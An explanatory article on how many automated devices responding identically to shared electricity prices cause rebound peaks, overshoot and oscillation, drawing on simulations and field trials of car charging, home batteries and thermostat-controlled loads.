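# Synchronized responses of many automated agents to shared price signals

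## Shared prices, automated responders and three ways they go wrong

A price signal is a price that a supplier or operator sends to users to change what they do or when they do it. Electricity companies use price signals to move demand out of the hours when power is expensive to produce. This works well when users respond a little and at different times, but it can fail when thousands of similar machines receive the same price at the same moment and respond in the same way. Their combined demand can pile up in the cheap period, exceed what the operator wanted, or swing back and forth. Electricity is the best-documented case, partly because power companies have used prices to steer demand for more than a century, and partly because a growing number of cars, batteries and heating systems now respond to those prices automatically.

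### Steering demand with a price

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. For most of the industry's history, operators met rising demand by starting more power stations. The International Energy Agency (IEA) explains in *The Value of Demand Flexibility* that this gets expensive because the stations that run only at peak times tend to be the inefficient ones. The simple gas turbines kept for peaks are about 30% less efficient than the combined-cycle plants that supply power all day. In many markets the most expensive station running sets the price for every generator, so the wholesale price, which retailers pay, can change a lot within a few hours. In Spain and Portugal on 1 November 2025, which the IEA picks as a typical day, it rose from around $10 per megawatt-hour in the afternoon to almost $120 in the evening.

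The alternative is to move the demand, which engineers call demand response. *A New Definition of Demand Response in the Distributed Energy Resource Era* (Mathieu, Verbič and colleagues, 2024) defines it as customers' equipment acting "voluntarily, actively, and temporarily" to adjust how much electricity it uses or produces in response to a signal. This excludes blackouts imposed by the utility, which are not voluntary, and more efficient fridges, whose savings are permanent. The signal can be a command, a measurement or a price. The practice dates back to at least the 1890s, when Samuel Insull, one of the industry's founders, used prices that varied by time of day to attract customers for the idle hours. In the 1950s, an Australian tariff moved water heating to periods of low demand.

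Prices can move flexible demand, meaning electricity use that can happen earlier or later without much loss to anyone. Electric car charging is an obvious example. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, notes that a home charger on a three-phase connection draws 11 kilowatts, more than the peak load of a typical single-family house, and replaces the energy from an ordinary day's driving in less than an hour. A car that is home from six in the evening until seven the next morning therefore needs to charge for less than one of those thirteen hours. Its owner has no reason to prefer a particular hour unless the price differs.

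For a long time, household meters kept the price of electricity from varying much by time of day. The US government guide *Time Based Rate Programs* explains that the traditional meter only adds up total use over the billing period, so the utility can only charge for the total, and customers never see that a unit costs more to produce at dinner time than at night. Smart meters record use about every fifteen minutes, which makes two kinds of tariff practical on a large scale.

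A time-of-use tariff charges different prices at fixed hours of the day. The guide describes the price for each period as "predetermined and constant". Britain's Economy 7 is an old example. The Energy Saving Trust's *Should I switch to a time of use tariff* describes it as the same seven cheap hours every night, which customers typically use to warm up storage heaters.

A real-time price, by contrast, follows current conditions, and the supplier or grid operator recalculates it every hour or every few minutes. People often use the name more loosely, for hourly prices set by an auction the day before. Ireland has had a tariff of this looser kind since June 2026. According to *Dynamic Price Tariffs for electricity*, from the Irish regulator CRU, the price changes every half-hour with the wholesale market, and suppliers publish the next day's 48 prices in advance. Economy 7 and the Irish tariff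 are both posted prices, meaning that the supplier announces the price and customers use as much as they like without submitting bids.

### Charging for side effects

Some prices exist to make people pay for harm they would otherwise ignore. The economist Arthur Pigou set out the idea in the 1920s. Suppose a dye works empties its vats into a river, and each batch costs the fishery downstream $50 in lost catch. A batch that earns the dye works $30 leaves the two businesses $20 worse off overall, but the owner still profits by running it. If the government charges $50 a batch, the owner drops that batch and still runs one that earns $80. The government doesn't have to work out which batches are worthwhile, because the owner compares what each one earns with the charge. This is a Pigouvian tax, or more plainly a side-effect charge, which is a payment equal to the harm an action does to others.

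Congestion is a side effect too. A household that switches on at the peak makes power more expensive for everybody else, and the same reasoning would justify a fee for AI agents that crowd a service other people need. But unlike the harm from the dye works, the harm from one more user depends on how many others are active at the same time. One more car charging at 2 a.m. does almost no harm when the rest of the street is idle, but a good deal when every neighbour's car is charging as well. So if an operator works out the right fee for the idle street and announces it to everyone, the fee may be wrong by the time everyone has responded.

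### What changes when a machine answers

People are bad at responding to electricity prices, for sensible reasons. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the savings are small, and that a rational customer may ignore them if paying attention is a nuisance. For example, if a car needs 7 kilowatt-hours and power is a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper at 2 a.m. than at 3 a.m., charging at 2 a.m. saves seven-tenths of a cent, which is too little for anyone to bother resetting a timer.

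A responder is a device or program, such as a car charger, battery controller or thermostat, that reads a price and changes its activity by a rule, without a person deciding each time. If its rule is to find the cheapest hour, it will act on a price difference of a tenth of a cent as readily as on one of ten cents. It starts the moment the cheap period opens, every night, including nights when a person would have forgotten, gone to bed early or been away. The manufacturer has copied the same rule into every other unit of that model, so ten thousand of these chargers facing the same prices make the same choice. Economists measure the strength of a response by its elasticity, the percentage change in use that a one percent change in price causes. *Power Grids and Real-Time Pricing*, a summary of work at MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society, notes that demand-response technology raises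 this elasticity.

Each owner only gains from this, and the power company gets the stronger response it wanted. But automation removes the variation in timing that existed when people ran their own appliances. Their different dinner times and forgetfulness spread demand out at no cost to anyone.

Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017), in *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, trace the problem to the way engineers design such devices. An engineer builds an appliance to react to a signal and assumes everything else stays fixed. This assumption is reasonable for one washing machine, which has a negligible effect on the grid, but it fails if the other washing machines react to the same signal.

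### Facilities built for users who are out of step

Almost every shared facility is deliberately too small to serve all its users at once. A bank does not hold enough cash to repay all its depositors on one morning, and a gym sells far more memberships than it has treadmills. Providing enough capacity for everyone at once would be very expensive, and it is not normally needed because users have their own reasons for turning up at different times.

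Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, uses a made-up but realistic set of 100 German single-family homes, about as many as share one local transformer, the device that steps the voltage down for a neighbourhood. The average home draws 7.2 kilowatts in its own busiest hour of the year. If those hours coincided, the street would need 720 kilowatts, but its combined load peaks at 169, on a February evening. A transformer with a comfortable margin above 169 kilowatts is enough as long as the homes' peaks stay spread out. Sixteen cars charging at the same time at 11 kilowatts each would draw 176 kilowatts on their own.

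People sometimes act in sync too. British grid engineers call it a TV pick-up when viewers of a popular broadcast all get up at the break to make tea, open the fridge and flush the toilet. During England's match against Germany at Euro 2020, NESO, which operates Britain's grid, saw demand rise by about 1 gigawatt at half-time and about 1.6 gigawatts after the final whistle. The whistle reached millions of people in the same second, though nobody intended it as a signal to the grid. Operators can at least have generation ready, because they know the kick-off time.

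Signals often keep people from acting at the same time. Nardelli and Kühnlenz mention traffic lights and the numbered tickets in a clinic's waiting room as everyday examples of coordination by signal. One road gets a green light while the other gets red, and each patient gets a different number. A single price broadcast to a whole country is the same for every charger, so it can show when power is cheap but can't single out half of the chargers to wait.

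### Herding, and what it produces

Herding means that many responders choose the same option at the same time because they follow the same signal or rule, as when every driver with the same navigation app turns down the same side street to avoid a jam. Herding itself is harmless if the street is wide enough for the extra traffic. If it isn't, one of three problems follows.

A rebound peak is a new peak in demand, made up of use that a price signal moved from another period. Similarly, if an office forbids lunch before one o'clock to get rid of the noon queue, the queue forms at one instead. Hirth remarks that the literature on car charging uses "herding" and "rebound peak" almost interchangeably, but herding refers to the chargers' behavior and rebound peak to the load on the transformer.

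Overshoot is a combined response larger than needed. For example, someone at the table says the soup needs a pinch of salt, and five people each add one. Each response can be reasonable on its own, but the total is too large, and none of the five could see the total.

Oscillation is repeated overshoot in alternating directions. Passengers on a small boat feel it tilt left and all hurry to the right, which tilts it right, so they all hurry back. This continues only if the passengers have something new to react to after each move. Whether automated responders do depends on how the operator sets the price.

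### Fixed prices and recalculated prices

If a supplier fixes the price at 10.0 cents for 2 a.m. and 10.1 cents for 3 a.m. all year, a hundred identical chargers choosing between those hours will all pick 2 a.m. every night. Hirth (2026), in *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks*, describes a time-of-use tariff as "a price path that does not respond". The price stays the same however many chargers pick 2 a.m., so it does nothing to spread them out. A fixed price can therefore produce a rebound peak, and the shift can overshoot what the supplier wanted, but the price cannot make the chargers swing from one hour to another.

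Now suppose the supplier recalculates each day's prices from the demand it saw the night before. After the first night, 2 a.m. looks crowded and 3 a.m. looks empty, so the new prices are 12 cents and 9 cents. All hundred chargers move to 3 a.m. The supplier then reverses the prices, and the chargers move back. In *The overlooked price feedback*, Hirth describes the same switching among identical home batteries. Once retailers expect the batteries to crowd into the cheapest hour, that hour becomes the most expensive one, and the batteries all leave it.

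Recalculation also has an advantage. A price that rises where users crowd gives some of them a reason to go elsewhere, which a fixed price never does. If the chargers differ from one another or respond mildly, a few leave the busy hour, the two prices draw closer together, and the pattern can settle. Whether it settles or swings depends largely on how strongly demand reacts to price compared with how strongly supply does. Control engineers call a fixed price open-loop and a recalculated one closed-loop, while economists call them exogenous and endogenous.

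Time-of-use tariffs can roughly be classed as "fixed" and real-time prices as "recalculated", but two cases do not fit. One is the price that a supplier publishes a day ahead, as in Ireland. Charging cannot change this price on the day it applies, but it can affect the price beforehand, through forecasts. Hirth explains that a retailer who ignores its customers' chargers will buy too little energy for the cheap hours and then have to cover the shortfall at the imbalance price, which the grid operator charges for differences between what a company scheduled and what it did. A sensible retailer therefore includes the expected charging in its bids at the day-ahead auction, which raises the price of the cheap hours before any cars plug in. How well this works depends on how good the forecasts are.

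The other awkward case is a local overload that the national price doesn't reflect. If cars all over the country charge at 2 a.m., the national price for that hour rises, but the cars on one street are too few to affect it. Even if the market recalculates the price every five minutes, it won't respond to the load on that street's transformer. A street where every house has an electric car can therefore overload its transformer even when the price is exactly right for the country.

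## Why identical responders choose the same moment

A car that needs three hours of charging and has six cheap hours to do it in can start at any time in the first three. When a thousand such cars are on the same tariff, their start times often cluster, which makes the load uneven. This happens partly because each car's charging is scheduled to minimize its bill, and partly because a price can make several start times equally good without giving anyone a reason to pick a different one from their neighbour.

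### All or nothing

A single car needs a certain amount of energy by morning, its charger has a maximum power, and its software has a list of the hourly prices. To find the cheapest plan, the software ranks the hours by price and schedules charging at full power in the cheapest hour, then the next cheapest, until the battery will have enough. At most one hour, the most expensive one it uses, is only partly used.

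Filling the cheapest hours first minimizes the cost of charging. Suppose a plan draws some power in a 9-cent hour while the charger still has room in an 8-cent hour. Moving a kilowatt-hour to the cheaper hour saves a cent, and the software can repeat this until the 8-cent hour is full or the 9-cent hour is empty. In symbols, the charger chooses the energy x_t for each hour t to minimize the sum of p_t × x_t, where p_t is the price. Each x_t must lie between zero and the most the charger can deliver in an hour, and together they must add up to the energy the car needs. The charger therefore runs at full power in hours priced below some cut-off and stays off in hours priced above it.

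Most demand responds to price gradually. When heating gets more expensive, a household turns the thermostat down a bit, because the last degree of warmth is worth less to it than the first. But a kilowatt-hour from 3 a.m. takes a car exactly as far as one from 2 a.m., so the owner gains nothing by splitting the charging between the two hours. The response would be more gradual if the cost of charging rose faster than the power, for example because the battery wore out disproportionately at full speed. Hirth's work on home batteries lists costs of this kind among the things that would let prices determine when each battery charges.

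Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, simulated many devices following this rule at once. They modelled a rural German network with 99 connections, mostly homes, and gave 30% of them an electric car, 30% a heat pump and 30% solar panels. Each car and heat pump minimized its own cost against the same prices, with no information about the others. In a winter week, the load on the local transformer peaked at 253% of its rating. When the cars started charging at scattered times around 6 p.m. and the heat pumps ran whenever the houses needed heat, the peak was 78.5%. The cars made the same trips and charged the same amount of energy in both cases.

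In a third run, a central planner scheduled every device to keep the peak low and got it down to 37.9%, the same level the network reached with no cars or heat pumps at all. The network therefore had room for all the extra demand, but the devices' individually cheapest plans didn't use it. The 253% figure comes from a stress case, though, in which the heat pumps were deliberately identical and oversized, every device knew the whole week's prices in advance, and the prices didn't react to the load.

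### A thousand cars and six cheap hours

Hein's prices varied every quarter of an hour, so there was always a cheapest moment to aim for. A time-of-use tariff with one flat cheap period seems safer, since no moment within the period is cheaper than another.

Suppose 1,000 cars each need 3 hours at 7 kilowatts, or 21 kilowatt-hours, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour from midnight to 6 a.m. If every car starts at midnight, the load is 7 megawatts until 3 a.m. and zero for the rest of the window. If half the cars wait until 3 a.m., the load is 3.5 megawatts throughout. Each owner pays $2.10 either way, and the supplier sells the same 21 megawatt-hours at the same price. Only the company that owns the cables and transformers has a reason to care, because it needs twice the capacity in the first case.

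If the chargers can pause, each car has 924 possible schedules for charging in six of the twelve half-hours, and all of them cost $2.10. Something other than price must therefore determine the schedule, often a timer set to the start of the cheap period.

In *Impact of Electric Vehicle customer response to Time-of-Use rates*, Jones, Vining and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of charging start time matters. They simulated ten real feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to a district, in an American metropolitan area where 13% of vehicles were electric. The cheap period began at 7 p.m. When the cars started charging right at 7, peak demand rose by as much as 20%. When they started at random times within the cheap period, with the same prices, the peak was 5% lower than with no time-of-use tariff.

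The supplier can't reliably fix this by adjusting the price. If it takes a hundredth of a cent off the half-hour from 2:00 to 2:30, every car's cheapest plan includes that half-hour and the load is 7 megawatts, though each owner saves only about a thirtieth of a cent. If it adds a hundredth of a cent instead, every car avoids the half-hour and the load is zero. The 3.5 megawatts the supplier wants are possible only when the prices are exactly equal, and then the load could be anything from zero to 7 megawatts.

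### Prices do not settle ties

This problem can also arise outside car charging. Economists call prices that balance supply and demand Walrasian, after the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. At these prices, it is possible to give every buyer one of the things they most want without running out. But Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015) point out in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?* that somebody still has to decide who gets what, because buyers who like two things equally at those prices may all choose the same one.

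Suppose there are 100 drivers and 100 parking spaces, one of them by the station. Ninety-nine drivers like the station space exactly as much as the one outside their own house, and the hundredth wants only the station space. A price of zero for every space balances this market, because everyone can have a space they're happy with if the ninety-nine park at home. But the price gives them no reason to choose home over the station. If each of them tosses a coin, about fifty cars turn up for the single space at the station.

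A rule such as "when in doubt, park at home" would solve this case. But Hsu and colleagues prove that no rule works in general if buyers have to settle on it before they know what the others want. They shuffle the market so that a buyer can't tell which of two equally good options is the contested one. Whatever rules the buyers follow, the contested good then has an average of (n − 1)/2 surplus buyers, or nearly half of the n buyers in the market.

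Competition tends to produce exact ties. At the lowest set of prices that balances the market, every good with a positive price has at least one more willing buyer than there are units. If nobody who went without the good were tempted by it, the seller could lower its price slightly without attracting anyone new, so the prices would not have been the lowest.

Hirth describes the same thing in electricity markets with a large fleet of identical batteries. Charging raises the price of the cheapest hours until it equals the price of the next cheapest, and households then have no reason to prefer one of those hours to another. Some division of charging among those hours would balance the market, but equal prices give households no incentive to follow it.

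How bad the ties are depends on how similar the buyers are. If every buyer values slot A above slot B by the same amount, then as soon as one of them is indifferent between the two at the going prices, all of them are. If the buyers' valuations differ, Hsu and colleagues show that the lowest balancing prices leave at most one surplus buyer per good, however many units there are and however buyers break their ties. Technically, the condition is that no combination of the valuations, each added or subtracted at most once, comes to exactly zero. Even tiny random differences between buyers are enough to satisfy it. (This is for buyers who each want one thing; the paper extends it to some who want several.)

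If drivers differed even slightly in how much they minded a late finish, finely graded prices could in principle sort them into different half-hours. But a charger instructed only to be ready by seven has no such preferences to act on, and the seller needs to know the preferences to work out the prices. Hsu and colleagues partly solve the second problem by showing that prices computed for one group of buyers work almost as well for a new group, provided there are enough units of each good. They assume, however, that the new buyers are drawn independently from the same population, which is a poor description of ten thousand copies of one program.

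*Computing Walrasian Equilibria* (2015), a follow-up, gives the exact condition under which nearly all balancing prices leave no surplus buyers. Identical chargers competing for a limited slot can't meet this condition, because if one would take the slot at a given price, all would, and the slot doesn't have room for all of them.

### How much a little correlation costs

Real chargers are neither perfectly identical nor fully independent, so it helps to have a measure for what lies in between. Suppose each of N chargers has a probability p of being on at a given moment. Let r be the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if their choices are independent and 1 if they always switch on and off together. The variance of the number of chargers that are on is

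N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

The formula sums N variance terms of p(1 − p), one for each charger, and N(N − 1) covariance terms of r × p(1 − p), one for each charger paired with every other charger. The number of covariance terms grows roughly with the square of N, so a correlation too small to notice between two chargers can account for most of the total variance across a city.

When each of 10,000 chargers is on with probability p = 0.1, an average of 1,000 are on. If the chargers are independent, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 30, so the number on nearly always stays between 900 and 1,100. With a correlation of just 0.1 between each pair of chargers, the standard deviation is about 950.

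The same formula shows how many independent chargers would produce swings of the same relative size. The variance of the *share* of chargers that are on is p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. For M independent chargers it would be p(1 − p)/M. Setting the two equal gives

M = N / [1 + (N − 1) r]

This is the effective number of independent responders. For 10,000 chargers with p = 0.1, it falls quickly:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the number on | Effective number of independent chargers |
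|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 301 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 949 | 10 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

As the number of chargers N grows, the equivalent number of independent chargers M approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between chargers. With a correlation of 0.1, the load from a million chargers varies as much, relative to its average, as the load from ten independent ones, so adding more customers no longer smooths it.

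In the formula, "a given moment" has to mean a moment picked at random from the cheap window. If every car starts at half past midnight every night, the load at that time doesn't vary from night to night, yet the grid still has to carry it. In the example of 1,000 cars, each car is on for half the window, so p is 0.5. If they all start together, r is 1 and the standard deviation is 500 cars, or 3.5 megawatts, as expected for a load that is 7 megawatts half the time and zero the other half. If each car tosses a coin to choose between the first three hours and the last three, r is 0 and the standard deviation is 16 cars, or about 0.1 megawatts.

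Engineers have long allowed for this when choosing equipment. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, use a rule for sizing transformers that Boiteux and Stasi worked out in 1964. For each customer, the transformer needs capacity equal to

average peak demand + λ × K × σ

where σ is how irregular the customer's demand is, K is how closely those irregularities coincide with everyone else's, and λ is a safety margin. A home charger's high power raises σ, and a tariff that gives every owner the same cheap hours can raise K as well. If all the customers are alike, K works out as one over the square root of the effective number M. For ten independent homes it is 0.32, and for ten homes in lockstep it is 1, so the allowance for irregularity roughly triples.

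### The Scottish and Southern trial

Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, looked for this effect in real charging data. Their trial was part of a project by Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks, which runs local grids in Britain. It covered 96 homes with electric cars, all from the Living Lab, a panel of volunteer households run by the research organization Energy Systems Catapult. Each home was on its own supplier's tariff, which was typically cheapest between 23:30 and 05:30. The company ev.energy scheduled the charging to fit those tariffs, without information about the load on the local network.

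Only the charging at the 96 homes was measured. The homes were scattered around the country, so no real transformer served them all. The researchers fed the data into computer models of two networks, one with 120 homes and one with 205, and varied the share of homes with a car from 10% to 80%. They gave all the homes without a car the same background load.

At shares of 10% to 20%, charging stayed spread across the cheap hours and made little difference. From about 20%, a separate peak formed near 01:00. It was about as high as the evening peak up to a share of 30%, and consistently higher beyond that. The researchers therefore put the critical share at 30%. It was the same for both networks, for each transformer size they tried, and whether the cars were near the transformer, far from it or scattered. The night peak was at most 2.4 times as high as the evening peak for the 120-home network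 with its smaller transformer, and at most 4 times as high in every other case.

The timing of the peak fits the example of the slightly cheaper half-hour. The cheap period typically began at 23:30, but the peak came an hour and a half later, at the lowest point in the price schedule that ev.energy used.

The critical share is more trustworthy than the ratios. At 30%, the larger network has about 62 cars, which the charging records from 96 homes can cover, but at 80% it has 164. The simulation must have reused some homes' records or filled the gap in some other way, and any copied record would correlate perfectly with the original. The smaller network doesn't have this problem, since 80% of 120 is exactly 96, and it still reached a ratio of 4 with the larger transformer. But using the same background load for every home without a car also removes some of the variety of a real street. The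 researchers went on to propose paying scheduling companies to spread out their charging.

Data from the same panel suggest a similar result without a simulated network. Rowland, in *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, reports smart-meter readings from 854 Living Lab homes in a typical week of November 2024, when no trials were affecting their use. In the 408 homes with an electric car and charger, demand spiked at 00:30, when the cheap rate of a popular tariff, Octopus Go, began, and dropped sharply at 05:30, when it ended. The night peak was twice the evening peak when about 48% of homes had an electric car, and around four times as high when every home had one. A straight line through those two points puts the peaks level when a little over 20% of homes have an electric car, which is reasonably close to Samende's figure. This only partly confirms that figure, because the homes came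 from the same pool of volunteers and many were probably on the same few tariffs.

### Field evidence from other countries

The cleanest test comes from Canada, where Bailey and colleagues randomly divided the owners of 202 electric cars in Alberta into three groups. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, a discount of about 19%, for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. A control group got no incentive. An app managed the third group's charging, staggering it when capacity was short. Electric cars were too sparse in the area for many of them to share a transformer, so the researchers grouped them into "virtual transformers" of ten cars each and added a standard household load. As in Britain, the study combined real charging with simulated shared equipment.

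The discount raised charging during the cheap hours by 54%, as the power company intended. Overload, measured as the energy above the transformer's capacity, fell by about 70% in the twelve expensive hours of the day and rose by 133% in the twelve cheap hours. In absolute terms, the increase was only slightly larger than the decrease. So the tariff mostly moved the overload and concentrated it in the hours just after 10 p.m., when it was worse than the evening overload had been.

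These percentages depend on the capacities that the researchers assigned, which they deliberately weighted towards tight ones. Average maximum demand does not depend on those capacities. For ten cars on the discount, it was 24% higher than for ten cars in the control group, and for ten managed cars it was 17% lower. The 24% increase is far smaller than the tripling in Hein's simulation. The Canadian drivers were people responding to a modest reward over a long window, and about half of their charging was already in the cheap hours before the experiment started.

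Bailey and colleagues also checked whether grouping cars at random had understated the result, since real neighbours may have similar jobs and commutes. When they regrouped the cars so that similar drivers shared a virtual transformer, overloads became more frequent, but this also happened in the control group, and the extra effect of the discount stayed about the same. Similar habits and a shared tariff both make charging coincide, but in this test neither seemed to magnify the other's effect.

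Hirth reviewed the research on car charging and found six studies with field data, including the British and Canadian ones. Five of the six report a new peak. In the Netherlands, van Montfoort and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 600 households, some of which paid an extra network fee for drawing more than 5 kilowatts between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. Those households moved their charging to after 2 a.m. without lowering their own peaks. For clusters of ten homes, the new overloads outweighed the relief during the hours when the fee applied. A version of the fee that applied around the clock had no such effect, which suggests that the shared end time caused the new overloads.

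In Flanders, Becker and colleagues used smart-meter data from 42,089 homes to build sample feeders. Feeders with high-powered car charging peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in winter, which the researchers attributed to the night tariff. Brylle and colleagues studied metered loads on Danish equipment and found that 76% of overloads occurred at night, when prices and general demand were low. The load on a transformer reached as much as 50% above its rating. These overloads are the closest thing to a rebound peak on working equipment, but the data included industrial sites as well as a residential substation, so cars may not explain all of them.

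The exception is a field experiment by Brinkel and colleagues with public charging stations in Utrecht. The transformers there were congested 1.3% of the time with price-optimized charging and 1.6% without it. But the operator had capped the cheaper price levels to avoid a delayed peak, so the result doesn't show that a plain price signal is harmless.

Two larger datasets confirm that drivers move their charging but can't show whether they then charge at the same moment. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical grid impact of in-home electric vehicle charging differs from predictions*, studied meter readings from about 1,600 homes with electric cars around Phoenix, Arizona, from 2014 to 2019. Owners on a special tariff charged more between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., its cheapest hours. Even so, across all the tariffs, a home with a car used 7% to 14% more electricity between 6 and 8 p.m. in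 summer, the system's peak, so plenty of charging hadn't moved. The load over the day also differed from earlier simulations. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Smart EV charging could save Australians $600 a year* that about 80% of charging on a network of more than 20,000 home chargers in Australia and New Zealand takes place off-peak. That figure comes from the chargers' manufacturer and doesn't show how the charging is distributed within the off-peak hours.

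### Why the peaks aren't higher

The measured peaks seem to stay down mainly because people don't plug in every night. Rowland says that owners typically charge at home two or three times a week. Suppose 1,000 cars each use 7 kilowatt-hours a day. If they all charge every night from midnight, the load is 7 megawatts for one hour. If each charges every third night, about 333 cars charge for three hours, and the load is 2.3 megawatts. The peak is a third as high for the same total energy, even though every car that charges still starts at midnight.

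This protection depends on owners choosing different nights. If they choose independently, the number charging varies by about 15 cars from night to night. If their choices have a correlation of just 0.05, it varies by about 106. Rowland gives the example of a bank holiday weekend, when many people want a full battery on the same morning. Cars can also all be unplugged at the same time. The head of a company that ran a small pilot in New England told Utility Dive that when the operators called for less demand one day in July, every home battery in the pilot responded and none of the car chargers did, because no cars were plugged in.

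Automation could weaken this protection, since an owner whose charger automatically selects cheap hours has a reason to plug in whenever the car is at home. In Hirth's simulation of a German neighbourhood, half the homes had a car that could also sell power back to the grid, and prices didn't react to the charging. With the cars plugged in whenever they were at home, the neighbourhood's peak rose by 260%, after allowing for the growth in total consumption, compared with 93% when each car was plugged in on only three days a week.

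Home batteries are always connected and can follow the same routine every day, so their charging shows what happens without driving habits. Hirth cites a British field trial by Lopez Garcia and colleagues of 708 batteries in low-income households on a tariff that was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. With the batteries installed, the homes' average demand peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above their previous evening peak.

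## How postponed demand builds a second peak

Car chargers can all start charging in the same hour on their first night because they follow the same list of prices. Other devices synchronize because of what happened earlier in the day. An air conditioner that stays off for three expensive hours leaves its room warmer than usual, so the room needs extra cooling afterward. If ten thousand air conditioners stay off for the same three hours, they all start at once when the price falls. Engineers call a similar surge after blackouts "cold load pickup". When power returns to a district, every fridge and heater has to make up for the time it was off, so demand is higher than it was before the outage.

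### How room temperatures line up

A thermostat keeps a room between, say, 20 and 21°C. The air conditioner cools the room to 20, switches off, and switches on again when the room warms to 21. Suppose 1,000 air conditioners each run half the time. At any moment some rooms are cooling and others are warming, so about 500 units are on and the load is steady.

When the price goes up, every air conditioner lets its room warm to 21.5 degrees and then runs just enough to hold it there while power is expensive. The warmest rooms reach 21.5 first and the coolest last, but after a few hours all 1,000 are at that temperature. A device's internal state is whatever it carries over from one moment to the next, which here is the room temperature. The rooms started with 1,000 different internal states, and the expensive hours have made them all the same.

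When the price falls, all 1,000 air conditioners switch on, and the load is twice its usual level. The rooms reach 20 degrees at about the same time, so the units switch off and the load drops to almost nothing. Then the rooms warm up together and the cycle repeats. Unlike car chargers on a fixed price, air conditioners can keep switching on and off together even if the price never changes again, because each cycle changes the temperature of their own rooms. This can continue until differences in insulation and size get them out of step.

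*Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses* (2012) shows the effect in simulations without any price. When a large population of thermostat-controlled devices lost temperature control for ten minutes, many rooms drifted above their upper limit, and consumption overshot as soon as control came back. In another run, the operator raised every thermostat's set-point (target temperature) by 0.4°C. Demand fell at once, then oscillated widely before gradually settling. Such swings can be about as large as the population's total normal consumption.

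Heating behaves in the same way. In simulations from *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023), the operator cut demand by lowering set-points by up to 2.8°C. Restoring them all at once produced a rebound that was about as large as the cut and lasted about an hour. *Limiting the rebound effects when utilising flexibility from heat pumps* (2026) describes large excess consumption while heat pumps bring houses back to their normal temperature, even if the operator blocks the pumps' auxiliary electric heaters.

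### Bidding air conditioners

Devices can bid for power, so that the hottest rooms are cooled first and the others wait. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (Nazir and Hiskens, 2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid every five minutes. Each unit bid between $10 and $50 per megawatt-hour, and bid more the further its room was above its set-point. A coordinator announced a base price, and raised it whenever demand at that price would have overloaded the local feeder. The feeder could carry 70% of the 5,600 kilowatts that all the units together could draw.

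For the first six hours the base price was $42, and most bids were too low to win. The rooms started at different temperatures but had warmed to nearly the same temperature by about minute 200. After six hours the base price dropped to $20. Almost every unit's bid was now above the base price, so demand hit the feeder limit and the coordinator raised the price to ration it. For the last four hours of this period, demand was flat and the rooms stayed close to their set-points, as intended.

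After twelve hours the base price dropped again, to $9, and demand began to swing widely, repeatedly hitting the feeder limit. Because $9 is below the bidding range, the bids now had little effect on which units ran. The units went back to their ordinary thermostat cycles, with their room temperatures still aligned. Bidding kept demand from exceeding the feeder limit but didn't stop the oscillation.

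Nazir and Hiskens then gave the households different set-points and got similar oscillations, because each bid depends on how far the room is from its own set-point. A room at 22 degrees whose owner wants 21 produces the same bid as a room at 25 whose owner wants 24. So the bids can converge even when temperatures differ from house to house. Varying the bid curves might help more. Their slopes differed only slightly between households, and Nazir and Hiskens list this lack of diversity among the causes of the oscillations.

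In a later paper, Nazir and Hiskens (2018), in *A Dynamical Systems Approach to Modeling and Analysis of Transactive Energy Coordination*, extended the model to batteries and other storage and worked out when such oscillations die down. In a simplified version with identical devices, let u be the share of devices running in one period. The share in the next period is α × u plus a constant, where

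α = a − γβK

Here a is the fraction of the stored energy that survives until the next period, γ is how much a device stores in a period of running, β is how steeply its bid falls as it fills up, and K is how strongly a higher bid raises its chance of running. Any deviation from the balanced level is multiplied by α each period. In the first example α is 0.8, so the deviation shrinks by a fifth each period. In the second α is −1.175, so if too many devices run in one period, too few run in the next, and each swing is 17.5% larger than the last until all the devices are on or all are off. The second example would suit badly insulated houses with powerful air conditioners and steep bids. These houses cool quickly, so their air conditioners stop bidding, but they soon warm up and need power again.

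### Empty batteries

A home battery's internal state is its charge. *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) models households that use an average of 0.5 kilowatts, each with its own random pattern of consumption but all with the same type of battery. Every hour, a controller compares the current price with a price limit that depends on how full the battery is. In one sample run, the limit is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour when the battery is full and 40 cents when it is empty. If the price is below the limit, the house runs on grid power and charges its battery at full speed. Otherwise it runs on the battery. The controllers don't use forecasts, and the households' demand doesn't affect the price.

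During a long expensive stretch, the batteries run down. Those in houses that use more power run out sooner, but the others eventually run out too. By then all the controllers will buy power at 40 cents. With a 10-kilowatt-hour battery that charges at 2 kilowatts, each house's draw rises from its usual 0.5 kilowatts to 2.5 for up to five hours.

Without batteries, the total load in the model stays close to its average and never reaches twice that level. With batteries, the load is often near zero or near its maximum, and seldom in between. Han and colleagues calculated that the chance of the load exceeding various multiples of its average rises sharply once the batteries are bigger than a certain size. They say these events can't be considered rare.

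The peak can also come when power is not at its cheapest. If the price falls from 60 cents to 38, about the average in this model, every empty battery with the sample settings starts charging. The drop may reflect only a slight improvement in supply after days of little wind, so the peak can arrive while generation is still short.

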